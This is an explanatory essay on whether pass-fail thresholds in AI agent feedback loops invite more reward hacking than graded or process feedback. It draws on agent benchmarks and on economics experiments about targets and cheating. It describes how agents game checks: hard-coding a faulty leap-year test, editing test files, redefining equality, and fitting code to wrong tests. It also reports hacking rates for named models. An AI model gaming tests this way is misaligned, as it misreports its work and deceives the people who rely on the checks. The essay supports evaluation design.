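# Do pass-fail thresholds in agent feedback loops encourage gaming more than graded feedback?

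## What are pass-fail, graded and process feedback?

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text) that completes a task over several steps, such as using tools or submitting work. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug might read the code, edit it, run the tests and return the result. Much of this work happens in a feedback loop, in which the agent submits something, receives a judgement of it and tries again. The judgement may be a pass or fail, a score, or comments on how the agent did the work.

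With any of these kinds of feedback, an agent can sometimes get a good result without doing the task. For example, a coding agent can write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, or it can edit the tests. Gaming, which machine-learning researchers call reward hacking, means raising the measured result without doing what the measure's designers wanted it to capture. This definition leaves out motive because a model that misreads a faulty test can submit the same code as one that deliberately exploits it.

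No published experiment seems to have changed only the form of feedback in an agent's loop (pass-fail, a score or comments) and measured the gaming that followed. The available evidence comes from studies of people working under targets and quotas, and from experiments on language models that changed something else as well. To use this evidence, we need to know which part of "pass-fail" each study varied.

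### Feedback in the loop and reward in training

Osmani's *Practical Loop Engineering* quotes Anthropic's description of a basic agent loop, in which the agent gathers context, acts, checks its work and repeats if needed. The agent itself decides when the work is good enough. In other loops, the agent doesn't make that decision. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, a user can type /goal followed by a condition, such as all tests passing. A second model then checks after every turn whether the condition holds, and the agent keeps working until it does.

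*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines this stricter kind of loop. A verifier V gives each attempt y a value V(y) of 0 or 1. The agent bases its t-th attempt on the task and the history, which contains every earlier attempt and the message that followed it. The loop ends if V(y) = 1. Otherwise, the environment adds a message to the history and the agent tries again, up to K attempts in total.

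The feedback in that loop is text that the agent reads. It doesn't change the model, and its effect ends with the task. A training reward is a number that a training algorithm uses to adjust the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour. The model may never see the number, but the adjustment affects every later task. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a method for training coding models, uses both text feedback and a training reward. After each attempt, the model sees one public test its program failed, and the training algorithm receives the share of hidden tests the program passed.

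Training strengthens any behaviour that scores well, including exploits. A model with fixed weights can also drift towards an exploit within a single task as it reacts to messages, which researchers call in-context reward hacking. The two are connected. Chen and colleagues swapped the expected outputs of two public tests in each problem and counted how often models fitted their programs to the wrong outputs. Earlier training by reward raised the count from 61 to 196 for one small model and from 229 to 855 for another, although the weights stayed fixed during the test. Findings about training rewards are therefore relevant to feedback loops, but they can't replace findings about the loops themselves.

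### Ten tests, one of them wrong

Pass-fail feedback has two possible values, depending on whether the agent's performance meets a threshold. Graded feedback is a score that rises with measured performance and has no single cut-off for success. Process feedback is a judgement of each step of the agent's work, not only its result.

Suppose a specification asks for a function that takes a year and returns whether it is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except century years not divisible by 400, so 1900 was not a leap year. Nine of the function's ten tests agree with the specification, but the tenth lists 1900 as a leap year. A correct function therefore passes nine tests and fails the tenth. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built hundreds of tasks this way by changing one expected value in an existing coding problem. They instructed the models to put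 the specification first, so a model could pass every test only by departing from it.

With pass-fail feedback, the agent submits its correct function and receives the message "failed". An honest agent rereads the specification, checks a few years by hand and finds no error. If it can open the test file, it finds the line about 1900, leaves the code alone and reports the contradiction. If the tests are hidden, it cannot tell a faulty test from a bug of its own, so it keeps looking. A gaming agent that can see the tests adds a line that returns "true" for 1900, or edits the tenth test, and passes.

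With graded feedback, the message is "9 of 10". The honest agent now knows that its code is nearly right and looks for the one case it still gets wrong. If it can't find that case, it can submit the function as it is and get nine tenths of the credit. The gaming agent still has a reason to add its line about 1900, because doing so would raise its score from 9 to 10.

Process feedback might read, "The code follows the specification, but the test for 1900 contradicts it." The honest agent has nothing to fix in the code and flags the test. The gaming agent gains nothing by special-casing 1900, because a judge reading the code would mark that step down. Its remaining option is to mislead the judge by making its reasoning look sounder than it is.

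The example is kind to process feedback, and partly for a reason that has little to do with form: whoever wrote that comment had read the specification. A judge with the same knowledge could simply have passed the code. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) ran into the same difficulty while training models to check mathematical solutions. It compared judgements of each step by a large checking model, judgements of the whole solution by that same model, and a mechanical check of the final answer. Step-by-step judgement won at every amount of data. But the whole-solution judgements also clearly beat the mechanical check, because the large model could catch solutions that reached the right answer by wrong reasoning. Some of the advantage lay in the judge, then. (The comparison was about accuracy; it did not measure gaming.)

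The distinction between outcome and process feedback comes from work on mathematics. An outcome check accepts flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck, as *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) explains. Under process supervision, a person marks every step. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) suggests, as a rule of thumb, judging outcomes where a reliable and complete measure exists and judging the process elsewhere. A set of ten tests is not a reliable measure if one of them contains an error.

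Process feedback can be either pass-fail or graded, because "process" describes what the judge looks at, while the other two terms describe the scale of the verdict. *Step-KTO* (2025), a training method for mathematical reasoning, has a model label each step of a solution "positive" or "negative" and add a short reflection. This is process feedback with a pass-fail verdict on each step.

### Three properties that "pass-fail" runs together

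When people call a loop pass-fail they may have any of three properties in mind. One is the shape of the reward, a step or a slope. If full success is worth 1, a step gives the leap-year function 0 for nine tests and 1 for ten, so the last test is worth everything. A slope gives 0.9 and then 1, and the last test is worth a tenth. Going from three tests to four is worth nothing on the step and a tenth on the slope. An honest result just short of the threshold, such as nine out of ten, is a near miss, and it's where the two shapes differ most. (An agent with fixed weights collects no payment, of course. "Reward" here means whatever its instructions and the messages define as success.)

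Feedback loops also differ in how much information their messages carry. Yen and colleagues varied this without changing the step or the stopping rule. Their least informative message on coding tasks was "Your previous solution failed the hidden tests. Please revise the code." A fuller version showed one or two of the failed tests, with the expected and actual outputs, and ended with a request not to hard-code those cases. Both are pass-fail loops, but the fuller message is more informative than a score of "9 of 10", which doesn't identify the failed test.

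On a benchmark of specialist knowledge graded against a list of criteria, agents given only the verdict later repaired 34.4% of the requirements that their first attempt had missed. The figure was 36.5% for fresh attempts with no feedback and 36.8% for agents given comments from a model that could not see the criteria. Comments from a model that could see the criteria about doubled the figure, to 73.8%. Yen and colleagues did not check how much of this success came from answers fitted to the criteria.

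More detailed feedback can help an agent solve a task honestly or game it. To special-case 1900, an agent has to know that a test uses 1900, so hiding the tests and reporting only "failed" guards against this. But it can also cause honest solutions to fail. In 15 of the 100 coding tasks that Yen and colleagues examined, the tests called a function that the prompt never named, so an agent could pass only by guessing the name or learning it from the feedback. They dropped those tasks from their main coding comparisons.

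The remaining property is what ends the loop. A 2026 protocol from the UK's AI Security Institute varies this within one experiment. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models resubmit up to 999 times, within a budget of millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). On four benchmarks of coding, mathematics and expert knowledge, a correct answer ends the run with no message. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, the model receives a score after each attempt. A second condition hides the verdict on every benchmark. The table compares these loops with the ones above.

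| Loop | Verdict | Message after an unsuccessful attempt | What ends the loop early |
|---|---|---|---|
| McFadyen and colleagues, four benchmarks | Correct or incorrect | Notice that the answer is incorrect | A correct answer, or a run of equivalent answers |
| McFadyen and colleagues, HealthBench | Points | "You achieved X out of Y possible points" | Every positive criterion met, or a run of equivalent answers |
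| McFadyen and colleagues, no feedback | Hidden from the model | "Your answer has been saved" | A run of equivalent answers |
| Yen and colleagues, coding | Pass or fail | Bare failure notice, or details of failed tests | A pass |
| Anthropic, /goal | Met, not yet met or impossible | The evaluator's reason | Condition met, condition impossible, or an error that the user has to fix |

Unlike the other four benchmarks, HealthBench combines graded feedback with a pass-fail threshold. The agent receives a score that adds up yes-or-no verdicts on criteria that physicians wrote, but the loop ends in success only at full marks. Comparing HealthBench with the other benchmarks would not isolate the effect of graded feedback, because their subjects and judges also differ.

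If the leap-year function is put into a loop that ends early only on a pass, the honest agent has no way to finish. It can resubmit the same correct code until it runs out of attempts or budget, or until the guard against equivalent answers stops the run, and each of those counts as a failure. The gaming agent finishes in one more turn. So part of the gaming that seems to be caused by the threshold may happen because passing is the only way to finish. Zhong and colleagues found that an option to stop and call for a human cut cheating sharply in some models.

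Anthropic's *Ralph Loop* plugin repeatedly feeds the agent the same prompt until the agent outputs an agreed phrase, the "completion promise", or reaches an iteration limit. A forum post, *Ralph-wiggum is Bad and Anthropic Should Fix It*, quotes the instructions of the official plugin for this technique. They forbid a false promise even if the agent believes the task is impossible: "The loop is designed to continue until the promise is GENUINELY TRUE." This rule prohibits gaming, but it also means that an honest agent with an impossible task must keep looping until it reaches the limit.

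The /goal command can also end with the verdict "impossible", but whether this would help here depends on the user's wording. If the condition is only "All ten tests pass", the agent can satisfy it by gaming. The verdict could help if the user added "and the code follows the specification", because the agent couldn't then satisfy the whole condition. The evaluator also runs no commands and opens no files, so it can judge only what the agent has shown in the conversation.

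Faulty tests are common enough for this to matter. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of a well-known benchmark of real software bugs. The company examined the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject working solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that a later review of SWE-Bench Pro, one of the four benchmarks in the table's first row, found roughly 30% of its tasks broken. Some were too strict, and others were too vague or misleading.

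### How often, how large, how harmful

"More gaming" can mean that gaming happens in more runs, inflates the result more when it happens, or does more damage to the work. Changing the form of feedback could increase one of these while reducing another. For example, graded feedback might lead more agents to exaggerate slightly, while pass-fail feedback leads fewer agents to exaggerate a lot, or the reverse.

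Most experiments on language models count the runs in which gaming occurs. Zhong and colleagues, for example, define the cheating rate as the share of impossible tasks that a model passes. A run that alters one expected value counts as much in that rate as one that redefines equality to make any comparison succeed. The size of the gaming is the gap between the measured result and the honest one. That gap is one test for the leap-year function and eight tests for an agent whose honest code passes two.

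Harm is separate from both frequency and size. One gaming agent adds a special case for 1900, which makes its calendar function wrong for that year. Another deletes the century rule, which makes its function wrong for 1700, 1800 and 2100 too. If no other test covers such a year, both agents go from passing nine tests to passing ten, so frequency and size are the same for both.

Chen and colleagues give an example of this. A model's first program passed all the correct tests, two public and sixteen hidden, and failed two wrong ones. The model saw one of the wrong tests and rewrote the program to satisfy it. The new program passed that test but failed most of the hidden tests.

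The measures can rank models differently. Chen and colleagues identified hacking in 879 turns by OpenAI's GPT-5 and 698 by Claude Sonnet 4.5 when both faced the same kind of wrong tests. The number of runs with hacking was almost equal, at 294 for GPT-5 and 297 for Claude. But GPT-5's hacking turns came from 30 problems, compared with 57 for Claude. GPT-5 also often reversed its bad edits once a correct test came up, and it solved more of the problems.

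## Why might a threshold invite more gaming, or less?

Economists debated this question long before language model agents existed, mostly in relation to bonuses. Companies commonly give each manager an annual budget target and pay a bonus to those who reach it. Michael Jensen, an economist at Harvard Business School, criticized the practice in *Corporate budgeting is broken* (2001) and, at greater length, in *Paying People to Lie* (2003). In his view, it taught managers to lie about what they could achieve to get an easy target, and then to manipulate their results. An agent rarely negotiates its target, but one that writes its own tests is in much the same position as a manager who sets her own budget.

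### Jensen's case for a straight line

Under the bonus plan that Jensen considered typical, a manager earns a flat salary until performance reaches about 80% of the target, at which point pay jumps. Pay then rises with performance up to a cap, often at 120% of the target, and stays flat beyond it.

A manager just under the hurdle gains a lot by moving next year's revenue into this year. Jensen describes a heavy equipment maker whose managers shipped unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands to book the sales in time. They then finished the assembly in a warehouse near the customer, at a cost that lowered the company's profit. A manager with no hope of reaching the hurdle has the opposite incentive. Her pay is the same however far she misses, so she does better to take next year's expenses now and save revenue for later. Managers near the cap also have a reason to hold revenue back.

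Jensen wanted companies to make managers' pay rise linearly with performance. Each extra unit of performance would then earn the same amount, so a manager would gain nothing except a little interest by shifting a sale from one year to another. Her pay would also no longer depend on the target, so she would have no financial reason to lie about what she could do.

He meant "straight" literally. Suppose the bonus is $10,000 at 80% of budget, $12,000 at 100% and $20,000 at 120%. A manager who hits the budget two years in a row earns $24,000 in bonuses. One who moves results between years to get 80% and then 120%, for the same total, earns $30,000. A graded score can also bend like this if, for example, the last few tests carry extra weight.

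Jensen conceded that dishonest managers might still inflate their numbers under a straight line, because their pay would still rise with every invented sale. His only remedies were good controls and heavy penalties. This concession matters a lot for agents, because a coding agent that special-cases a test is closer to a manager who invents a sale than to one who moves a sale from January to December. Whether a straight line also discourages invention depends on the downside of a false claim for the person who makes it, which Jensen didn't model.

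### A model of false claims

In *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?* (2010), Cadsby, Song and Tapon imagine a person who produces q honest units and reports q + c, where c is the number of false claims. Pay depends on the report, and nobody checks it. The only deterrent is the psychological discomfort of lying, G(c), which they call guilt for short. An honest report causes no guilt, so G(0) = 0. Guilt never falls as false claims increase, but it may jump at the first one, since some people find even a tiny lie painful. U is utility, the value the person gets from money.

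Under a target, the person receives a bonus B if her report reaches t, and nothing otherwise. If her honest output falls short, she needs exactly c* = t − q false claims. With fewer she gets no bonus, and with more she gets no extra money. So she faces a single yes-or-no decision, and she cheats if

U(B) > G(c*).

The model predicts that a person whose honest output falls short of the target is more likely to cheat the closer she is to it, because guilt doesn't fall as c grows.

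Under a piece rate, the person receives k for every unit she reports. False claims raise her utility from U(kq) to U(k(q + c)), and she can make as many of them as she likes. If no number of false claims brings in more than it costs in guilt, she reports honestly. Otherwise she adds claims as long as the next one gains her more than it costs. She stops at the number ĉ where the two are equal:

k · U′(k(q + ĉ)) = G′(ĉ).

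The left side is what a little more cheating adds to her utility, and the right side is what it adds to her guilt.

Cadsby and colleagues set B = k·t, so that a person who reports exactly the target earns the same under both schemes. Making c* false claims then earns k·c* under the piece rate, while under the target it earns the whole bonus, which is at least as much and usually far more. So anyone who would rather make c* false claims than none under the piece rate would also cheat for the target, but the reverse doesn't hold. That is probably the intuition behind Jensen's proposal. But it only compares the two schemes at c* false claims, and a person on a piece rate can choose to make more or fewer.

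The table lists the possible combinations, with the letters Cadsby and colleagues gave them. Each entry is the scheme that produces more false claims.

| | No false claims under the piece rate | Fewer than c* | Exactly c* | More than c* | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats for the target | b: target | c: target | d: equal | e: piece rate | f: piece rate |
| Doesn't cheat for the target | a: equal | g: piece rate | impossible | h: piece rate | i: piece rate |

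Jensen is right about people in cases b and c and wrong about those in the five cases from e to i. Most people might belong to case b, so the number of cases doesn't show how often he is right. That depends on how people's guilt grows as they lie more. He tends to be right about people who feel little guilt about a small lie and much more about a bigger one, and he can be wrong about people who feel very guilty about the first lie and only slightly worse with later ones. Theory alone can't show which kind of person is more common, so Cadsby and colleagues ran an experiment and found that people cheated more under the target.

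The model also assumes that guilt is the same under both schemes, which the researchers themselves doubted. Someone who works hard and narrowly misses a target may find the rule unfair and use that as an excuse. An agent whose correct leap-year function fails because the test is wrong seems to have a better excuse than most.

The model covers two reward schemes. Under both, the person knows her own output and reports it once, so the model has no bearing on how much a feedback message should reveal or on what happens when passing is the only way out of a loop.

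### Two kinds of reluctance

In the experiment, people made words from jumbled letters, with a target of nine words. Reaching the target earned $3.60, while the piece rate was $0.40 a word. For simplicity, this example treats utility as equal to money.

First take a person whose guilt, in dollars, is G(c) = 0.5c², where c is the whole number of false words she reports. If she has eight honest words, she needs one false word to reach the target. That brings in $3.60 and causes $0.50 worth of guilt, so she cheats. With seven honest words, she needs two false ones, which cause $2.00 worth of guilt, and she still cheats. With six, she needs three, which cause $4.50 worth, so she reports honestly.

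Under the piece rate she never cheats. One false word earns $0.40 and costs $0.50. Two earn $0.80 and cost $2.00, and the gap only widens from there. This is case b for someone with seven or eight honest words, and it's the world that Jensen had in mind. (The example depends on whole words. If she could claim 0.4 of a word, it would pay her to do so.)

If a person has G(c) = 2 + 0.1c for any c above zero, her first lie costs $2.10 and each further one only ten cents. Under the target, she cheats whenever she would otherwise fall short. Even if she has no honest words, nine false ones cost $2.90 and earn $3.60. She stops at nine words because a tenth would earn nothing.

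Under the piece rate, c false words leave her with a net gain of

0.4c − (2 + 0.1c) = 0.3c − 2.

With six false words she is 20 cents worse off than if she had been honest. With seven she is 10 cents better off, and each additional false word adds another 30 cents, so in the model she never has a reason to stop (case f). If extra money meant less and less to her, she would stop at some point, though perhaps only after many false words. She also cheats when she already has nine honest words, whereas under the target she would have no reason to.

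Most people presumably fall between these two. Suppose guilt is G(c) = 0.05c², which rises steadily but much more gently than in the first example. Under the piece rate, such a person claims four false words whatever her honest output, while under the target the number depends on how far her honest output falls short. The table gives the false words for all three people.

| Honest words | 0.5c²: target | 0.5c²: piece rate | 2 + 0.1c: target | 2 + 0.1c: piece rate | 0.05c²: target | 0.05c²: piece rate |
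|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No limit | 0 | 4 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No limit | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 2 | No limit | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 | No limit | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 4 | No limit | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 7 | No limit | 7 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | No limit | 0 | 4 |

In the last two columns, a person with the same conscience cheats more under the piece rate when she has eight honest words, but more under the target when she has two. With none, she gives up on the target but still overstates her piece-rate claim. So even an employer who knew everything about people's consciences would still need to know how well they do when they are honest before choosing a scheme.

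An agent may have nothing like guilt, but instructions and training can make it reluctant to game, and that reluctance could take either form. One model might slightly misreport a borderline result but refuse to rewrite the tests. Another might resist every shortcut at first, then show little reluctance once it has taken one.

### Scores with a ceiling

Cadsby and colleagues put no upper limit on what a person could claim, but many of the scores that agents receive have a maximum, such as passing every test.

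Suppose nobody can report more than nine words, so the target is at the top of the scale. False claims under the piece rate then can't exceed c*, which eliminates cases e, f, h and i. The second person, who had no limit before, now cheats under the piece rate only if she has two honest words or fewer, because cheating is worthwhile for her only if she can add seven false words. Under the target, she still cheats whenever she falls short. Of the five cases that favoured the target, only g remains, in which someone is too far from the target to reach it by lying but will still tell a few small lies for a piece rate.

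For test suites, then, the model somewhat supports Jensen's view but doesn't settle the matter. Its support is much weaker for open-ended scores, such as the speed of a program or the profit of a simulated business, because the runaway cases remain possible.

### The case for stopping

A threshold gives a person no reason to continue once she has reached it. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, used the term "satisficing" for looking until you find an option that is good enough and then stopping, whereas a maximiser keeps looking for the best. Stopping has an advantage when the measure is only roughly right. Early gains in a score often come from real work, but the later gains that a maximiser keeps pursuing are more likely to come from flaws in the measure.

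Satisficing limits how much people game a threshold but does little to limit how often they do it. Someone who finds lying easier than working will still lie, but only as much as she needs to pass.

The threshold also needs to be below the maximum score. If it is "all ten tests pass", an agent can meet it only by getting the maximum. If it is nine, the correct leap-year function passes despite the faulty test, so the agent has no reason to add a special case for 1900. However, a function with a real bug may also pass if it happens to agree with the faulty test. Whether the lower threshold is better depends on how often the tests are wrong compared with the code.

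People also tend to do more when they have a goal, which is a practical argument for setting demanding thresholds. Jensen quotes a review by the psychologist Edwin Locke, who put the average improvement in real organisations at 16%. Jensen replied that almost none of the research on goal-setting had measured the gaming that came with it, and that goals were worthwhile only if the extra output outweighed the damage. He guessed that it usually didn't, but admitted he had no good statistical evidence either way.

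### Timing, effort and the step

The formal argument for straight-line pay is older than Jensen's. Holmström (2016) explains it in his Nobel Prize lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, with a salesperson who can see her running total and gets a bonus if she reaches a monthly target. If she has already reached the target, or is far short near the end of the month, she may push sales into the next month to get a head start. Under straight-line pay, one more sale earns her the same amount regardless of the date or her total, so she gains nothing by waiting.

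Holmström and Milgrom (1987) proved this formally in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*. In the version Holmström describes, the salesperson sells one unit or none in each period, and she decides how hard to try after seeing everything that has happened so far. If her attitude to risk doesn't change with her wealth, the employer does best to pay the same amount for every sale, whenever it comes. She then works equally hard throughout. The two economists attributed the result partly to her range of choices, since someone with many ways to respond can find and exploit the bends in a complicated pay rule.

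Like this salesperson, an agent in a feedback loop sees how it has done and then chooses what to do next. But moving sales between months has no obvious counterpart within a single task.

The theorem covers timing and effort but assumes the salesperson can't invent a sale. Elsewhere in the lecture, Holmström uses a different model to show that straight-line pay can also invite manipulation. In that model, the measured result is x = e₁ + e₂, where e₁ is useful work and e₂ is manipulation. The employer values only e₁ but pays α for each unit of x.

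Suppose each activity costs the worker half its square. She chooses e₁ = e₂ = α, so manipulation grows in step with useful work. After subtracting both costs, the total value left for employer and worker is α − α², which peaks at α = ½. At α = 1 the worker does the ideal amount of useful work, but the manipulation is so costly that no value is left. So a slope can be too steep, and the size of the reward tied to a score may matter as much as whether the score is graded or pass-fail. An agent instructed that only the score matters faces a steep slope.

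A theorem also supports step contracts. James Mirrlees studied a worker whose result is effort plus luck, x = e + ε, and asked how an employer could get full effort without making a cautious worker bear the risk of bad luck. In the simplest case, luck adds between zero and one unit, so any result below the agreed effort proves that the worker slacked. The employer can penalise those results and pay a flat wage for all others, and a worker who puts in the agreed effort bears no risk.

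When luck follows a bell curve, a very bad result is close to proof that a worker slacked, though never conclusive. Suppose a diligent worker averages ten units and a slack one nine, with a standard deviation of one. A result of six is then about 33 times as likely to come from the slack worker, and a result of four about 245 times as likely. So the employer can set a very low bar and penalize anyone who misses it very harshly. A diligent worker will almost always clear the bar and collect a steady wage. Mirrlees proved that if there is no limit to how much the penalty can hurt the worker, the employer can get as close as she likes to the ideal outcome by lowering the bar and raising the penalty together.

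Holmström calls the example "extremely unrealistic", and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016) notes that later work concentrated on situations where such a contract would be infeasible. The example relies on a worker who can affect only her average result. The scheme performs poorly if she learns something before she chooses her effort, as the salesperson does. Uncertainty on the employer's side also favours linear pay. *Approximate Optimality of Linear Contracts* (2022) finds that linear pay comes close to the best possible once there is enough uncertainty, in a model where workers differ in ability and only they know how able they are.

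The temptation to game a threshold depends heavily on how high it is set. Mirrlees's contract sets it so low that honest workers seldom come near it, so few of them are tempted by a near miss. Near misses happen very often when the threshold is at the limit of what honest work can achieve.

### Which claims to check

Both schemes need checks, but Cadsby and colleagues point out that the checks should differ. Under a piece rate, the costliest lies are large claims, so the employer should be more likely to check larger reports. Under a target, that rule catches almost nobody, because a cheat has no reason to report much more than nine words, and her report looks the same as an honest report of nine. The employer does better to check a random sample of everyone who claims to have reached the target.

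The share of successful claims the employer has to check depends on what a person loses when caught. In the earlier example, the person with eight honest words and G(c) = 0.5c² gains $3.60 from one false word and feels guilt equivalent to losing $0.50. If she loses only the bonus when caught, the employer has to check more than 86% of successful claims to keep her honest. If she also pays a $10 fine, 23% is enough. But Cadsby and colleagues warn that audits may replace guilt instead of adding to it. If knowing that someone might check removed her guilt, the employer would have to check over 26%, even with the fine.

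The rule for piece rates can itself create a threshold. If the employer checks every claim above 15 words and none below, people who cheat will claim just under 15. The employer can avoid this by making the chance of inspection rise gradually with the size of the claim.

For agents, the equivalent of the random sample is to read the code or logs from some of the runs that passed, including unremarkable ones. With an open-ended score, the reader can start with the highest results. That doesn't work with a test suite, because an agent that games the tests can get the same ten out of ten as one that solves the task. This is true whether the agent's feedback was a pass or a score.

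## Do people cheat more for a target than for a piece rate?

In the experiment by Cadsby and colleagues, students who could earn a bonus for reaching a target of nine words made almost three times as many false claims as students who earned a fixed amount for every word. Few experiments compare the two kinds of pay directly, and this one has important weaknesses. Its task comes from an earlier, better-known experiment that is easy to mistake for evidence on the same question.

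### A goal compared with no goal

The earlier experiment is in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, 2004). In each round, 154 undergraduates had one minute to make as many English words as they could from seven letters. They did two practice rounds, then seven experimental rounds. The researchers set the goal at nine words a round because only about a tenth of the 70 other students in a pilot test could reach it.

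One group of students was told only to do their best. A second group had a goal of nine words a round but no bonus for reaching it. Students in both groups received a flat $10. Each student in a third group had the same goal and got an envelope of 14 one-dollar bills, from which they could keep $2 for every round in which they reached it.

Afterwards, the students checked their own words with a Scrabble dictionary and ticked a box for each round in which they had made at least nine valid words. The experimenters left the room, and the students put their workbooks and answer sheets into separate sealed boxes, so a false tick looked impossible to trace. But in an extra eighth round, each student had a different set of letters, which let the researchers match each workbook to its answer sheet without learning whose they were.

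| | Do your best | Unpaid goal | Paid goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 57 | 44 | 53 |
| Valid words per round | 5.46 | 5.83 | 6.17 |
| Students with at least one false claim | 10.5% | 22.7% | 30.2% |
| False claims in rounds with exactly eight valid words | 4 of 27 (15%) | 10 of 29 (34%) | 16 of 33 (48%) |

The goal mainly changed how many students made false claims. Those who made any did so in an average of one and a half to just over two rounds in every group, and the differences between groups could easily be due to chance. Students with a goal produced slightly more valid words, but the gains were not statistically significant, perhaps because a one-minute limit leaves no room for persistence.

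Schweitzer and colleagues had expected money to make people lie more. The paid group did lie more than the unpaid one, but not by enough to rule out chance. So people may lie about reaching a goal even if all they gain is the satisfaction of saying they reached it. But the evidence for the unpaid goal is fairly weak. The researchers used one-sided tests, and the difference between 22.7% and 10.5% was barely significant (p = 0.048). A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.096.

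Some of the false claims were probably honest miscounts. If they all were, students should have understated their results about as often as they overstated them, relative to their opportunities for each. This was roughly true in the do-your-best group, but in both goal groups overstatement was clearly more common.

Students who took unearned money nearly always lied on the answer sheet first, as if that entitled them to it. Anyone in the paid group could have taken all $14 from the envelope, but only one student took money for a round that he or she had admitted missing, and that was $1.

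The experiment shows that a threshold leads to more false claims than no threshold, but it doesn't compare a threshold with a score. The do-your-best students earned the same whatever they reported, so they had no financial reason to lie and no goal to fall short of. Nobody was paid by the word. A piece rate would have given the do-your-best students a reason to lie too, and we can't tell from the experiment whether they would have lied less than the students with a goal. The equivalent experiment on an agent's feedback loop would compare a pass-fail verdict with no verdict.

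### The eighth word

The students with goals lied most often when they had eight valid words. In the two goal groups, 22 students made a false claim in at least one round and admitted missing the goal in at least one other. They averaged 7.46 valid words in the rounds they lied about and 5.00 in the rounds they reported honestly. Better players being less honest can't explain this difference, because it compares each student's own rounds.

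Schweitzer and colleagues had predicted this for two reasons. People find a small lie, such as turning eight into nine, easier to justify than a big one. They also find it more painful to admit a narrow failure than a wide one. Someone who misses a flight by two minutes keeps imagining how she could have caught it, while someone who misses it by two hours does not. The formal model of false claims accounts for only the first reason.

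Honest mistakes explain part of the pattern. A student who has eight valid words and one that breaks the rules, such as the plural of a word already on the list, may count nine. A student with four valid words is very unlikely to make that mistake five times. The do-your-best group gives a rough idea of how often this happened, because those students also ticked the box when they claimed nine or more words. They made a false claim in 15% of the rounds in which they had eight, so perhaps a third of the paid group's false claims at eight words would have occurred without any goal. The remaining effect is still large, but it is based on about 30 rounds per group, and some students contributed several of them.

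### Nine words or each word

Cadsby and colleagues kept the letters, the seven rounds and the nine-word target, and changed what the other students earned. Their 158 participants were business and economics students at a Canadian university. One group received $3.60 for each round with nine or more words, and another received $0.40 a word. A third group competed in a tournament, where students earned $3.60 for each round in which they reached the 85th percentile of the people in the room.

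The checking was also stricter. Another student marked each workbook using a word list and a dictionary. The owner then got it back and could correct the marking before writing down a total. The researchers could therefore distinguish students who left marking errors in their favour uncorrected from those who changed correct marks to raise their score.

| | Target | Piece rate | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
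| Students | 56 | 52 | 50 |
| Valid words per student, all rounds | 43.78 | 41.56 | 42.38 |
| False words per student | 4.34 | 1.52 | 1.58 |
| Rounds with a false claim, per student | 1.61 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Cheated at least once | 54% | 33% | 32% |
| Cheated at least once by overruling the marker | 46% | 25% | 26% |

People produced about the same amount of honest work under all three schemes. They produced more false words under the target than under either of the other schemes, and both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.024).

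In rounds where students claimed false words, they averaged about 2.7 under the target and 2.5 under the other two schemes, so the lies were about the same size. But more students lied under the target, and those who did lied in about three rounds each instead of two. Before the experiment, Cadsby and colleagues had worried that a piece rate might encourage fewer but bigger lies, since a single false word earns only 40 cents, but for most students it didn't. Cadsby told the Red Deer Advocate that people seemed "much more tempted if they could tell a small lie" and collect a lump sum for it.

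The result is weaker if we count only the lies that increased a student's pay. With a target of nine words, a student who finds seven and reports eight gains nothing from the lie, and one who reports twelve gains nothing from the last three. In the target group, about a quarter of the false words for which a student had overruled the marker earned nothing. Some students may have thought that reporting exactly nine would look suspicious, and others may have believed that a word missing from the dictionary was real.

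Excluding these words, the target group made 0.50 false claims for each round in which cheating could raise their pay, against 0.18 under the piece rate. That difference falls just short of significance (p = 0.057), as does the difference in the share of people who cheated, 41% against 25% (p = 0.079). The difference in the share of rounds with a lie that raised pay is significant, at 17% against 6% (p = 0.005). This stricter count also somewhat understates the gap between the groups, because it removes many sincere mistakes from the target group but leaves them in the piece-rate group. The evidence that targets make people cheat more often seems stronger than the evidence that they increase the total number of false words.

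A more serious problem is that each pay scheme was tested in only one session, so anything else that affected cheating in that session would look like an effect of pay. For example, a few people in one session might have joked about cheating, or an assistant might have read the instructions more sternly in another. The p-values don't account for this because they were calculated as if the 158 students were independent observations, even though there were only three sessions.

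The schemes also differed in how much they paid for honest work. An average student who reported honestly could earn about $16.60 over the seven rounds on the piece rate, but could expect closer to $4 with a target, because the target of nine words was the 85th percentile in a pre-test. Some of the cheating in the target group may therefore have come from feeling underpaid rather than from being paid in steps. The tournament is some evidence against this, since it offered the average student about as little as the target did, yet students in it cheated no more than those on the piece rate.

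The tournament was also pass-fail, because a student got either the whole $3.60 or nothing. But nobody knew how many words would be enough to win, so a student with eight couldn't know whether one false word would secure the money. Perhaps a threshold is most tempting when people know exactly where it is. However, cheating in the tournament took money from a fellow student, while cheating for a target took it from a research grant, so we can't tell from this experiment which explanation is right.

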